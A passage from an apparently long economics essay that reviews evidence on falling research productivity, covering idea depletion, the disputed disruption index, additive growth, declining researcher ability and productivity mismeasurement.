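If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the number of records per year stays constant, which matches the flat patenting Kortum wanted to explain. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explains why anyone would keep paying for so much research. A patent covers a percentage improvement, and the same percentage is worth more in a larger economy.

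This result holds whatever numbers are in the hat, as long as they don't change. But the size of each improvement depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly techniques become rarer as they get better. The table shows, for three different tails, the best technique researchers would typically have found after a given number of draws.

| Upper tail | 1,000 draws | 1 million draws | 1 billion draws |
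|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 100 | 99.9 | 99.9999 | 99.9999999 |
| Exponential: chance of beating x is e^(−x) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto: chance of beating x is x^(−3) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

With an even spread there is a ceiling, and researchers soon get so close to it that further search is almost pointless. With an exponential tail, every thousandfold increase in draws adds the same amount, 6.9, to the best technique. The first such increase doubles it, but the next raises it by only half, so percentage growth fades even if research keeps growing exponentially. With a Pareto tail, every thousandfold increase multiplies the best technique by ten. Kortum showed that exponentially growing research produces steady exponential growth only if the upper tail has this Pareto shape.

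The Pareto case also gives the idea production function, with the exponent of the tail as β. If the chance of beating x is x^(−3), doubling the record makes the next success eight times rarer, while the average percentage gain from a success stays the same. On this interpretation, Jones's estimate of β = 3 for the American economy describes how quickly ideas become rarer as their quality rises.

With an exponential tail, no single β would describe the search. Raising the record from 10 to 20 would make success about 22,000 times rarer, and the next doubling would reduce the chance of success by a far larger factor. Research will get harder faster than the historical estimates imply if the true tail is thinner than Pareto further up, and more slowly if it is fatter. Past discoveries provide little evidence about which is true, because they come from the part of the distribution that people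 have already searched.

The result also depends on the hat never changing. If each discovery raised all the remaining numbers in proportion, the chance of beating the record would never fall, and a constant number of researchers could produce steady growth forever, as Romer assumed. This alternative is partly true. The transistor, for example, made possible many devices that nobody could have built from vacuum tubes. Opportunities become depleted only if discoveries use them up faster than they create new ones.

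### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern (not Charles Jones), proposed another reason why research gets harder. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) argues that new researchers have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it, and that each generation has more to learn. They can study for longer, or learn a narrower field and work with people who know the neighbouring ones. Even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever, each researcher has fewer years to look for them or needs more colleagues.

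Jones found both responses in American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade.

Innovators now start their careers later and don't make up for the lost time. *Age and Great Invention* (Benjamin Jones, 2010) finds that beyond early middle age, they are no more productive than their predecessors were. As a result, they have fewer productive years. The loss is especially large if people have the most raw ability when they are young, because they now spend those years studying.

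Longer training and larger teams seem to explain only part of the fall in research productivity. Ritter points out that the number of researchers has risen a great deal even after discounting for longer training, and a rough calculation supports this. If Jones's trends had held from the 1930s to the 2000s, inventors would have started about four years later, losing a tenth of a forty-year career, and teams would have tripled in size. Even if the larger teams achieved no more than the small ones used to, output per researcher would have fallen by a factor of a little over three, compared with the factor of 41 that Bloom and colleagues found for research productivity.

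The calculation leaves out any harm from narrow expertise, such as researchers missing a connection to a field they never studied, so the true effect could be larger. But longer training and larger teams seem unlikely to account for most of the decline.

Machines could relieve the burden of knowledge, because a program that has absorbed a whole literature can be copied, and the copies need no training. If good ideas are running out, machines can still search faster, but searching faster doesn't make each attempt more likely to succeed or increase the number of ideas left to find.

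### Does knowledge make further knowledge harder to find?

If fishing out explains the decline, researchers should find less as the stock of knowledge grows. Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested this with data on American firms and found that firms produced more new knowledge as the stock of existing knowledge grew. The highest research productivity of any firm also rose over time. They conclude that fishing out can't explain the decline and that economists should look for other causes.

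Their definition of fishing out is stricter than the one in the idea production function, though. They ask whether the amount of new knowledge falls as the stock grows, whereas Bloom and colleagues ask whether the percentage growth falls. Suppose β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced. The same researchers then add twice as much to the stock each year, but the percentage growth halves, so this counts as fishing out only by Bloom and colleagues' definition. For the amount of new knowledge to fall too, β must be above 1, as it is for the whole economy.

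The disagreement is real, but comparing firms may be a poor way to detect a shortage that affects them all. A firm that knows more than its rivals can be better at research even while the whole industry is running out of things to discover. In a statistical model, a shared shortage would appear as a decline common to all firms from year to year. Klüppel and Knott do find such a decline after accounting for knowledge and research labour. The decline could come from depletion or from something else.

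The evidence from patents is less encouraging. Lyu studied 308,000 American patents from 1977 to 2006 and found that accumulated knowledge had a negative effect on innovation overall, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Neither study refutes the other, because one measured firms' output and the other measured the content of patents.

A longer history might help to distinguish a lasting decline from a pause. In *Are 'Flow of Ideas' and 'Research Productivity' in secular decline?*, Sornette and Cauwels (2022) construct indices for the physical and life sciences in continental Europe, Britain and the United States from 1750 to 1988. They find that the flow of ideas has declined since the early 1970s and research productivity since the early 1950s. They also find waves that coincide with the three industrial revolutions, most clearly in Britain.

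The waves fit Cowen's view better than Gordon's, because they suggest that a slack period can end. The decline in the flow of ideas is less certain than the long historical record makes it look, because it rests on fewer than twenty years of data. Recent discoveries are also the hardest to judge, since some only turn out to be important decades later. Sornette and Cauwels also say that their results refute the gradual progress assumed in growth theory, which is a strong claim to base on an index of scientific ideas.

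Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024) reports that another group tried to measure knowledge from the structure of citations, using 213 million papers published between 1800 and 2020. The number of papers grew exponentially, but the group's index of knowledge grew by roughly equal amounts each year, with occasional changes of pace after major breakthroughs. This matches Kortum's model with an exponential tail, in which exponentially growing effort produces linear results.

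The resemblance may mean less than it appears to, because the index has no natural unit and a different scale could turn a straight line into a curve. Xiangyi Meng, a physicist who was not involved in the work, told Physics World that papers vary too much in quality to be a reliable measure of effort and that research funding might be a better one.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

The most widely publicised evidence for a slowdown in science comes from Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the 2023 paper's measure. A paper has probably made the work it built on less relevant if later authors cite the paper without citing that work, and has probably added to that work if they cite both.

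The measure, called the CD index, runs from −1 for work that only consolidates to 1 for work that only disrupts. It uses three groups of later papers, usually those published within five years. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

For example, if six later papers cite the paper but not its references, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Park, Leahey and Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and found that the average score had fallen by around 90%, to almost zero.

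Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that a paper with no recorded references scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because nobody can cite its references and so B and R are zero. A bug in the plotting software had left all items with a score of 1 (972,161 papers and 142,362 patents) out of the published histograms, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

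Most of the papers and patents recorded as having no references probably did have some. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of 100 of each and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. They concluded that the average disruptiveness score fell mostly because databases came to miss fewer references. When they shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same, the average score declined in almost the same way.

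Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when they use their critics' methods. They applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts separately for papers without references, to their original data. Scores still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They say that shuffling citations preserves one component of the index, so the shuffled citations should show a similar decline. When they remove that component, scores fall in the real citations but stay flat in the shuffled ones.

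They also criticised SciSciNet, the free database that Holst and colleagues had used for papers. The original study had used Web of Science, which is not free. About 20% of the SciSciNet sample was not research, including obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss, which cite nothing. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them.

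This weakens the claim that missing references distorted the original study, at least for papers. But the critics also removed the papers with a score of 1 from the original Web of Science data, and the curve flattened there too. This test removes real breakthroughs along with the errors, but it shows that the average depends heavily on about 4% of the papers.

The remaining decline is also much less dramatic than the headline figure. A fall of 0.082 is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but Park and colleagues point out that most papers score close to zero, so a difference of this size is about the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize. Missing references probably explain much of the 90% fall in papers, though a smaller decline is probably real. The evidence for a decline in patents is stronger, since even the critics' preprint found some decline there.

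*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, three years after the critics submitted their work. The published critique has a milder title, according to which dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. But Vincent Ginis, who led the research, said in a press release from VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, that almost all of the decline disappears once they correct the errors. He added that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* judged the question "moot".

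Another objection to the index is that reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a study and its sources, even if the study is just as original as its predecessors. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) makes this criticism and also describes work by Macher and colleagues, who found many patent citations missing from the original data. When they restored the missing citations, they found that disruption was rising in several patent fields related to information technology. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index as a measure of innovation altogether.

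Wu, Park, Leahey, Funk and colleagues list 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies use the same index and share its faults, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. Studies that don't use citation data are more informative. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in how often new firms displace old ones and in how different new car models are from existing ones.

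One study of 41 million papers found that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes the original finding similarly, saying that breakthroughs still happen but are a shrinking share of a growing literature.

Kortum's model also predicts a steady number of breakthroughs from a rapidly growing search. But the same pattern would appear if scientists divided the same amount of work into more papers, or if universities rewarded safe projects. Even a completely reliable measure of disruption couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

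### New fields for old ones

One objection to the depletion view is that people start new fields when old ones yield fewer discoveries. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) compares this to music. Progressive rock produces less new material than it did in the 1970s, but hyperpop emerged in the 2010s. Anyone who studied only progressive rock would conclude that musicians were running out of ideas. Similarly, engineers might struggle to fit more transistors on a chip but still improve computing by, for example, running many processors in parallel or writing more efficient software.

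The disruption studies give this view some support. Wu and colleagues list studies that found rising disruption in artificial intelligence research after 2014 and in fetal surgery, fields that are young or changing fast. Another study found that highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, especially in information technology.

The usual answer is that research productivity also fell in the national totals, which include new fields. New fields have kept appearing since the 1930s, but they have not been productive enough to make up for the growing difficulty of research elsewhere.

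That answer covers only about eighty years, and the starting date favours the depletion view. By Gordon's chronology, inventors made the central discoveries of the second industrial revolution before 1900, and the economy was still benefiting from them in the 1930s, so research productivity measured from then starts near a peak. If great new fields come in waves, the totals include the long decline of one wave and the brief rise of the next, which is too little history to judge how large a later wave could be.

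National totals also can't show whether ideas are scarcer or people are searching for them less effectively. Works in Progress suggests that people may have switched to less effective ways of doing research without noticing. Academic research has displaced much of the work that industrial laboratories used to do, and academics gain status from citations whether or not their findings are useful. By some estimates, scientists spend nearly half their time applying for grants. High housing costs also keep researchers out of the cities where they would be most inventive.

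Bad academic incentives surely explain some of the decline, and reforms could raise research productivity even if good ideas are getting scarcer. But these incentives seem unlikely to explain all of it. Research productivity also fell steeply at chip makers and private seed companies, which don't depend on grants or citations and have strong commercial reasons to do research well.

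## View two: the decline comes largely from how it is measured

Some critics think it is too early to ask why research productivity fell, because much of the fall may come from how economists measure it. They make three complaints. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so steady absolute gains look like a slowdown. Their count of researchers may overstate research effort, because the average researcher has become less able. Official statistics may also miss much of the growth that research now produces.

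How much of the decline each complaint could explain depends on which part of the calculation it affects. Research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of only about 1.8. Even if statisticians had missed so much recent output that TFP growth never really slowed, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, because research effort rose that much.

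### Percentages or bushels

Whether research productivity appears to fall can depend on whether growth is measured in absolute or percentage terms. According to Clancy's review for the OECD, American corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year between 1980 and 2008, from roughly 100 bushels to 150, while American agricultural research stayed about constant. Research productivity therefore held steady when measured by bushels added, but fell by a third when measured by percentage growth, which slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%.

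Clancy warns that the actual calculations are not quite so simple, and those for corn are less favourable to this view. Total agricultural research was flat, but Bloom and colleagues find that research on corn alone rose at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009. If they are right, each corn researcher's contribution fell in bushels as well as in percentage terms.

Research productivity in chips falls when measured by percentage growth in chip density, but rises when measured by the number of transistors added. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) cites Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who count how many transistors each researcher adds per year and conclude that the number has risen a lot. By the figures of Bloom and colleagues, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so the yearly gain per researcher grew by a factor of more than 100,000. It is implausible that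 engineers became 100,000 times better at their jobs, so for chips the absolute measure seems to be the misleading one.

For the whole economy, measuring absolute rather than percentage gains makes the decline much smaller, though still very large. TFP grew about 1.5% a year and roughly tripled over the seventy years, so a 1% improvement in the 2000s was about three times as large in absolute terms as one in the 1930s. Dividing the 41-fold fall in research productivity by 3 leaves a fall of about 14-fold in the absolute gain per researcher.

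Bloom and colleagues measure growth in percentages because standard growth models use them, and they concede that their finding is really about exponential growth. One of them, Michael Webb, gave a more intuitive reason at a conference on the paper, which Scott Alexander describes on the blog Slate Star Codex. If someone discovers a material that makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension, a chip can hold 5% more of them, whether it held a hundred before or a million. If discoveries work like this, percentage growth is a way of counting them.

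This is convincing for chips but less obvious for the economy as a whole, because there is no equally simple reason why a typical discovery in farming or retailing should raise output by the same percentage no matter how productive the industry already is.

Alexander accepts the percentages but thinks they should surprise nobody. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, it would have gone from 2% a year in 1930 to about 50%, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million by 2018. Alexander therefore treats constant growth from exponentially rising research as the null hypothesis, the result to expect unless there is evidence against it. This is a fair point about how alarming the finding should be, but it doesn't make the decline any smaller. Alexander also explains the pattern by low-hanging fruit, which is the depletion view.

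Percentage growth is also the right measure for judging forecasts of acceleration, since growth accelerates only if the percentage rate rises. Doubling that rate would take the same amount of research whether people describe the past as steady or as slowing.

### Additive growth

Philippon, an economist at New York University, goes further and doubts that technology grows exponentially at all. In the additive model, TFP rises by the same amount b every year:

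A after t years = starting level of A + b × t

Philippon sets American TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then. That increase was 2.45% growth in 1947, but only about half that rate after 40 years, when TFP had about doubled, and about 1% after 60 years. On this account, the American productivity slowdown is to be expected, because equal yearly increases are a shrinking percentage of a rising level.

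To test the idea, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, then used both to predict TFP from 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the early period about equally well, but in the later period the exponential curve ended up far too high, while the line stayed close to actual TFP. Philippon then compared ten-year forecasts for 23 countries since 1890, and the additive model did better in every one. Even in Taiwan, where TFP rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, growth seems to have been linear.

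Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeat the comparison more formally. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not one of the other two Joneses in this debate.) They start by giving the exponential model a 90% probability, then update it according to how well each model would have predicted American TFP ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 do not settle which model is better. By the 1980s, however, the additive model has almost all the probability, and it keeps it except for a short dip in the 2000s. The results also favor the additive model in most of the other countries they study, but not in Ireland, and are ambiguous for China.

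This is good evidence against growth at a constant percentage rate. It is much weaker evidence for a straight line, since Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject models with a gentler upward curve. Semi-endogenous growth models can produce such a curve, because percentage growth also declines in them if β is above zero and research effort grows more slowly than it used to.

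A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* relays another criticism, that exponential curves fit longer periods better in a fair comparison, and that a straight line fits recent data well mostly because of how the models treat random errors. Callum Jones and colleagues have since tried several other specifications, including trends that shift at unknown dates, and the additive, straight-line model still performs better. But they also need a shift around 1930 to fit the American record, so they don't claim that a single line fits all of it.

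The line fits best when technology, as measured by TFP, includes the gains from a better-educated workforce. When Philippon removes those gains, the yearly increases in TFP appear to shrink over time, though the trend is not statistically significant. Schooling can't keep lengthening as fast as it did in the twentieth century, so future increases may be smaller than past ones.

Philippon also argues that exponential growth has implausible implications. If the American productivity boom of the 1930s had happened twenty years earlier, Philippon calculates, output today would be about twice as high under exponential growth and about 15% higher under additive growth. The doubling, which does seem absurd, follows only in Romer's case, where β is zero and a head start lasts forever. In Jones's version, much of an early lead fades because it makes later discoveries harder.

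The main problem with using additive growth to answer Bloom and colleagues is that research effort has grown. If the yearly step has been constant since about 1930 while research effort rose 23-fold, each researcher now contributes one twenty-third as much to it. (The earlier figure was 14 because the absolute step grew somewhat in Bloom and colleagues' data.) Callum Jones and colleagues infer from the equal steps that β is close to 1, the value at which constant research effort produces a constant absolute gain. That inference works only if research effort hardly grew. They point out that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity, but the rest would have to have shrunk a great deal to offset that increase.

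Philippon recognises the problem, since in the simplest additive model more researchers would produce larger steps. One solution Philippon offers amounts to assuming the exponential tail in Kortum's model, where exponentially growing research improves the best idea by equal steps. So when the number of researchers is growing, additive growth may need the depletion view to work.

### What additive growth would mean for acceleration

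For anyone hoping for faster growth, the additive model is gloomier than the finding of Bloom and colleagues, even though its yearly steps have not shrunk. If TFP keeps rising by equal steps, its growth rate falls towards zero. Extending Philippon's yearly step of 0.0245 to the year 2100 puts TFP at 4.75 times its 1947 level, growing at only about 0.5% a year.

Incomes would grow somewhat faster than TFP, because firms invest in more capital as technology improves. In Philippon's model, output per hour eventually grows about 1.4 times as fast as TFP, and the yearly gain in dollars keeps getting larger. Philippon is right that this isn't stagnation, but the percentage growth rate would still fall over time.

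Growth did accelerate over the long run, so the steps must have become larger at some point. Philippon finds that they grew in Britain between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830, based on income per person, and in the United States around 1930. He connects these breaks with general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that many industries can use. Growth looks roughly linear between the breaks.

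This challenges the accelerating-growth prior in a different way than the depletion view does. Roodman's curve represents acceleration as a continuous process in which each rise in output helps cause the next. If growth instead accelerated in three jumps, there is no smooth curve to extend, and three jumps are too few to predict the date or size of a fourth.

The jump around 1930 gives at least a sense of scale. Callum Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly step rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, with TFP in 1890 set to 1. If the step grew 3.5-fold again today, American TFP growth would rise from about 0.9% to about 3% a year and then start to decline. That would be a historic boom, but for explosive growth, with output rising 30% a year, the step would have to grow more than twentyfold, even allowing for the extra capital.

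Philippon expects equal steps because most discoveries don't feed back into discovery. Better microscopes help scientists find new drugs, but the drugs don't lead to better microscopes. Growth would be exponential only with that kind of feedback. Philippon thinks computing comes closest to having it, and that in services such a loop seems "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution". The additive model therefore describes an economy with little feedback, so its good record since 1930 is no evidence about how fast an economy with strong feedback would grow.

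### Less able researchers

The second complaint is about how researchers are counted. A growing profession usually has to take people it would once have turned away. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate how much this lowered the ability of the average American researcher.

In their data, the share of the workforce doing research rose from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. It rose because the share of workers with a degree grew from about 10% to 37%, even though a smaller share of graduates became researchers. If the most able people were already going to college in 1960, the students added as college enrollment expanded were, on average, somewhat less able, and some of them became researchers.

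Ability isn't directly visible in the data, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college, how good they are at research and how good they are at other graduate jobs. People choose whether to go to college and then which kind of work to do. Ekerdt and Wu adjust the model until it reproduces the choices and earnings in the data.

Two main patterns in the earnings data suggest that people on the margin of entering or leaving research are less able than the average researcher. First, pay became more unequal among researchers and other graduates as their numbers grew, as one would expect if newcomers were less able than those already there. Second, in a survey that followed the same graduates for several years, researchers who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed.

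The 2024 version of the paper estimates that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The version forthcoming in the *American Economic Review* uses data up to 2021 and estimates a fall of 37% to 53%, depending on the specification.

The 2026 appendix to the paper provides further evidence for this. In it, Ekerdt and Wu compare the test scores of two generations of young Americans, surveyed from 1979 and from 1997. Among those who became scientists or engineers, scores were lower and more spread out in the later generation, but the scores of other workers showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, adjusted for the year of the patent. The patent result is weaker evidence because, as Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge, the burden of knowledge could also make young inventors less productive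 without making them less able.

The estimate of 37% to 53% depends heavily on the first clue. In their model, Ekerdt and Wu attribute the entire rise in pay inequality among graduates to differences in ability. American pay became more unequal for many reasons, and if some of them had nothing to do with selection, the true fall in ability is probably smaller. However, Ekerdt and Wu show that their model agrees well with earlier research on how much the expansion of college lowered the average ability of graduates.

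The model also assumes that the distribution of ability in the population never changed, so it measures only the effect of selection. Researchers may have improved in other ways. Philippon cites Hsieh and colleagues, who argue that in 1960 discrimination kept many talented women and black men out of the careers that suited them best. As those barriers fell, some of the new researchers will have been better than those already in the jobs.

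### Did dividing by wages already correct for this?

Ekerdt and Wu show that dividing research spending by wages accounts for less able recruits only with the right wage.

Dividing research spending by the average wage overstates the growth in research input if researchers' average ability falls as their number grows. Suppose a country has 100 researchers who each supply one unit of ability, and a unit costs $100,000 a year. Spending is $10 million, and dividing it by the average wage of $100,000 gives 100. The country then doubles its research staff, and average ability falls to 0.75 units. It now has 150 units of ability, which cost $15 million. But the average wage has fallen to $75,000, so the same division gives 200. The fall in ability lowers spending and the average wage by the same proportion, so it cancels out, and measured research input doubles even though total ability rises by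 only 50%.

Dividing by the cost of one unit of ability, $100,000, would give the correct answer of 150, but in practice nobody can observe that cost without first knowing how able the researchers are. Bloom and colleagues use the average wage of male graduates instead of researchers. This hardly helps, because Ekerdt and Wu find that nearly all of the decline in researchers' average ability comes from the expansion of college, which lowered the average ability of graduates too. The number of researchers that Ekerdt and Wu count directly also grew about as fast after 1960 as the effective number in Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that the wage adjustment corrected for little of the decline in ability.

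Ekerdt and Wu's criticism is correct, but it changes the estimates only modestly. If ability fell by 37% to 53%, the recent research workforce was equivalent to one about half to two thirds its size with the earlier level of ability. Applied to the whole period since the 1930s, that would reduce the 41-fold fall in research productivity to between 19- and 26-fold. For the period from the 1960s to the 2000s, which matches their data better, an eightfold fall becomes a four- or fivefold one.

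Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply that researchers' ability fell by 0.8% to 1.2% a year. Correcting for this has nearly the same effect as using a wage series that grows one percentage point a year faster, which Bloom and colleagues had already tried. With that series, research productivity still fell by 4.1% a year.

Alexander heard some people at the conference take a more extreme view, that only the few best researchers in a field make any progress, and they would have joined it anyway, so expanding the field adds nothing. Five geniuses and five careerists would discover as much as five geniuses and 500,000 careerists. Even then, a larger population should contain more geniuses, and the American population has grown about 2.5-fold since 1930. If useful research effort grew only that much, instead of 23-fold, research productivity still fell by a factor of about 4.5.

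### What a fall in ability implies for future growth

The ability correction matters more for forecasts than for the size of the past decline. Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional, because average ability stops falling once the research share of the workforce stops rising. But duplication of work increases whenever the number of researchers grows, even if their share of the workforce stays the same.

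If falling researcher ability explains part of the decline, discovery has not become harder as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated. In the 2024 version of Ekerdt and Wu's paper, correcting for ability lowers β from about 1.7 to 0.9. Both figures are below Bloom and colleagues' 3.1, mainly because Ekerdt and Wu start in 1960 and use slower growth in research, 2.6% a year. Keeping growth constant after TFP doubles takes more than three times the research effort if β is 1.7, and slightly less than twice the effort if it is 0.9.

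Long-run growth would be higher too. If the population grew by 1% a year, Jones's model would predict income growth of 1.08% a year instead of 0.58%. That is a large difference over a century, but 1.08% is still about half the historical American rate. The correction makes a slowdown less severe and any future surge in research effort more productive, but it doesn't make growth accelerate without such a surge.

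### Growth that the statistics miss

The third complaint is that researchers produce more than official figures record. Statisticians struggle to adjust prices for better quality, and they leave out most of the value of free services such as online maps. Guzey concludes that TFP shouldn't be used to measure innovation. Shkliarevsky (2022), in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, repeats this criticism and Guzey's verdict that "We don't really know" whether research productivity is falling.

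TFP is a poor measure of ideas, and patent counts give a different picture. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms now obtain more patents for a given amount of research. The case for a decline therefore has to rest more on other measures, several of which don't come from national accounts. Counts of bushels and transistors, for example, don't depend on estimates of quality. Clancy notes an objection from Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume, that chips have also improved in ways that density leaves out, such as energy efficiency. These gains are real, but to cancel an 18-fold fall in research productivity, the ratio of the true rate of progress in chips to the rate of growth in density would have to be 18 times what it was in 1971.

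For mismeasurement to explain the decline across the whole economy, the growth that statisticians miss must also have increased over time. Suppose that TFP grew by 1.8% a year in the 1930s and 1% in the 2000s, roughly the ratio that Bloom and colleagues found. If statisticians missed half a percentage point in both periods, true growth fell from 2.3% to 1.5%, and the 41-fold decline in research productivity becomes 35-fold. If they missed half a point in the 2000s and nothing in the 1930s, the decline becomes 27-fold. The second case is generous to the measurement explanation, since official figures in the 1930s also left out a lot, such as the hours that piped water saved a family.

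When a better product replaces an old one, statisticians often assume that the price, adjusted for quality, changed as much as the prices of products that survived. If the new product is a bigger improvement than this assumes, they record too much inflation and too little growth. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that this error hid about half a percentage point of American growth a year from 1983 to 2013, mostly in hotels and restaurants. The paper also finds that the error didn't get much worse after 2005, so it can't explain why growth slowed then.

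Computers and software are a more obvious possible source of measurement error, because they improve so quickly. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) tested whether such errors explain the slowdown in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* They agree that official figures understate how fast computer equipment improved. But American factories made more of that equipment between 1995 and 2004 than afterwards, so correcting the error adds more to growth in the earlier, faster period and makes the slowdown slightly larger. They argue that free digital services make people better off, but mainly by improving how they spend their leisure, which GDP was never meant to measure.

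*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) tests the measurement explanation against the size of the slowdown. US output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. If growth had not slowed, the US economy would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015. Syverson finds that published estimates of the internet's value to consumers fall far short of that amount. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used the most information technology.

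Both papers are about the slowdown since 2004, which is a small part of the fall in research productivity since the 1930s. If missing output can't explain the recent drop in growth, it is unlikely to explain why a 23-fold increase in research effort did not raise growth.

### The productivity J-curve

A subtler version of the third complaint is that some growth is missing from the statistics at first and appears in them later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that this happens whenever firms adopt a general-purpose technology, because they have to make investments that accountants don't record, such as new procedures and training.

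If ten people in a firm of 100 spend a year reorganising the work around new computers, statisticians count the labour of all 100 but only the goods that the other 90 make, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. When the new procedures raise output in later years, statisticians count the extra goods but not the earlier investment that made them possible, so productivity seems to grow faster than it really does. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

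When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this kind of investment in computer hardware and software, American TFP at the end of 2017 is 15.9% higher than the official figure. That gap is substantial, but much smaller than the rise in TFP between the 1930s and the 2000s, when it roughly tripled. Even if the whole gap had opened in twenty years, it would amount to about 0.7 percentage points of unmeasured growth a year. Adding that to measured growth of 1%, and adding nothing to growth in the 1930s, would still leave a 24-fold fall in research productivity.

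The J-curve might distort the long comparison in another way. In the 1930s American firms were benefiting from decades of investment in electric factories, so measured growth may have been too high. In the 2000s they were still reorganising around computers, so it may have been too low. This would exaggerate only the smaller part of the decline, the 1.8-fold drop in TFP growth.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) finds that American manufacturers became less productive when they first adopted AI and tended to do better later. This pattern fits a J-curve, but adoption may simply have disrupted production, in which case statisticians are right to record the early losses. Forecasters should also be careful with the upward part of the curve, because if AI brings a burst of measured growth, some of it may be the delayed return on investments that nobody counted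 at the time.

### How much of the decline is left

If researchers' ability fell by 37% to 53% over the whole period and missing output explained the entire slowdown in TFP growth (more than the evidence supports), research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 11 to 15 instead of 41. Also counting absolute gains would reduce the fall to about four- or fivefold, but that would answer a different question, not correct an error.

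The decline is therefore smaller after accounting for measurement problems, but it is still real. The argument against renewed acceleration starts from the claim that growth per researcher is falling, and that claim still holds. The next step, that opportunities for discovery are running out, is somewhat weaker, because part of the apparent rise in difficulty came from a change in who was doing the research.

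## View three: ideas are still found but raise growth less

Few economists dispute that growth per researcher has fallen. The OECD review finds considerable consensus about the data, and economists disagree mostly about how to interpret them. Some who accept the decline think researchers still find ideas about as easily as before, but that something between the laboratory and the wider economy keeps those ideas from raising growth as much.

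### Two steps from research to growth

Research raises growth in two steps. Researchers find ideas, and firms then use them to produce more. Bloom and colleagues measure research at the start and growth at the end, without counting the ideas. That omission makes no difference in Romer's model, because output grows at the same rate as the stock of ideas. In the abstract of their published paper, Bloom and colleagues write of "ideas, and the exponential growth they imply", as if new ideas always brought such growth.

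Asterisk gives an imaginary case in which plant breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers don't buy them, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or think switching is risky. Yields stop rising even though the research is going as well as ever. Anyone who divided yield growth by the number of researchers would wrongly conclude that breeders were running out of ideas.

Slow adoption could explain a fall in research productivity for crops, but it can't easily account for the 18-fold fall for chips. Transistor density is a property of the chips themselves, so it doesn't depend on how many customers buy them or how well they use them.

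### Four meanings of "harder to find"

To separate the two steps, Fort and colleagues used patents as a direct measure of ideas. They linked American patents to Census records of nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. They counted patents only from applications filed through 2016, because patent offices take years to decide. They also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

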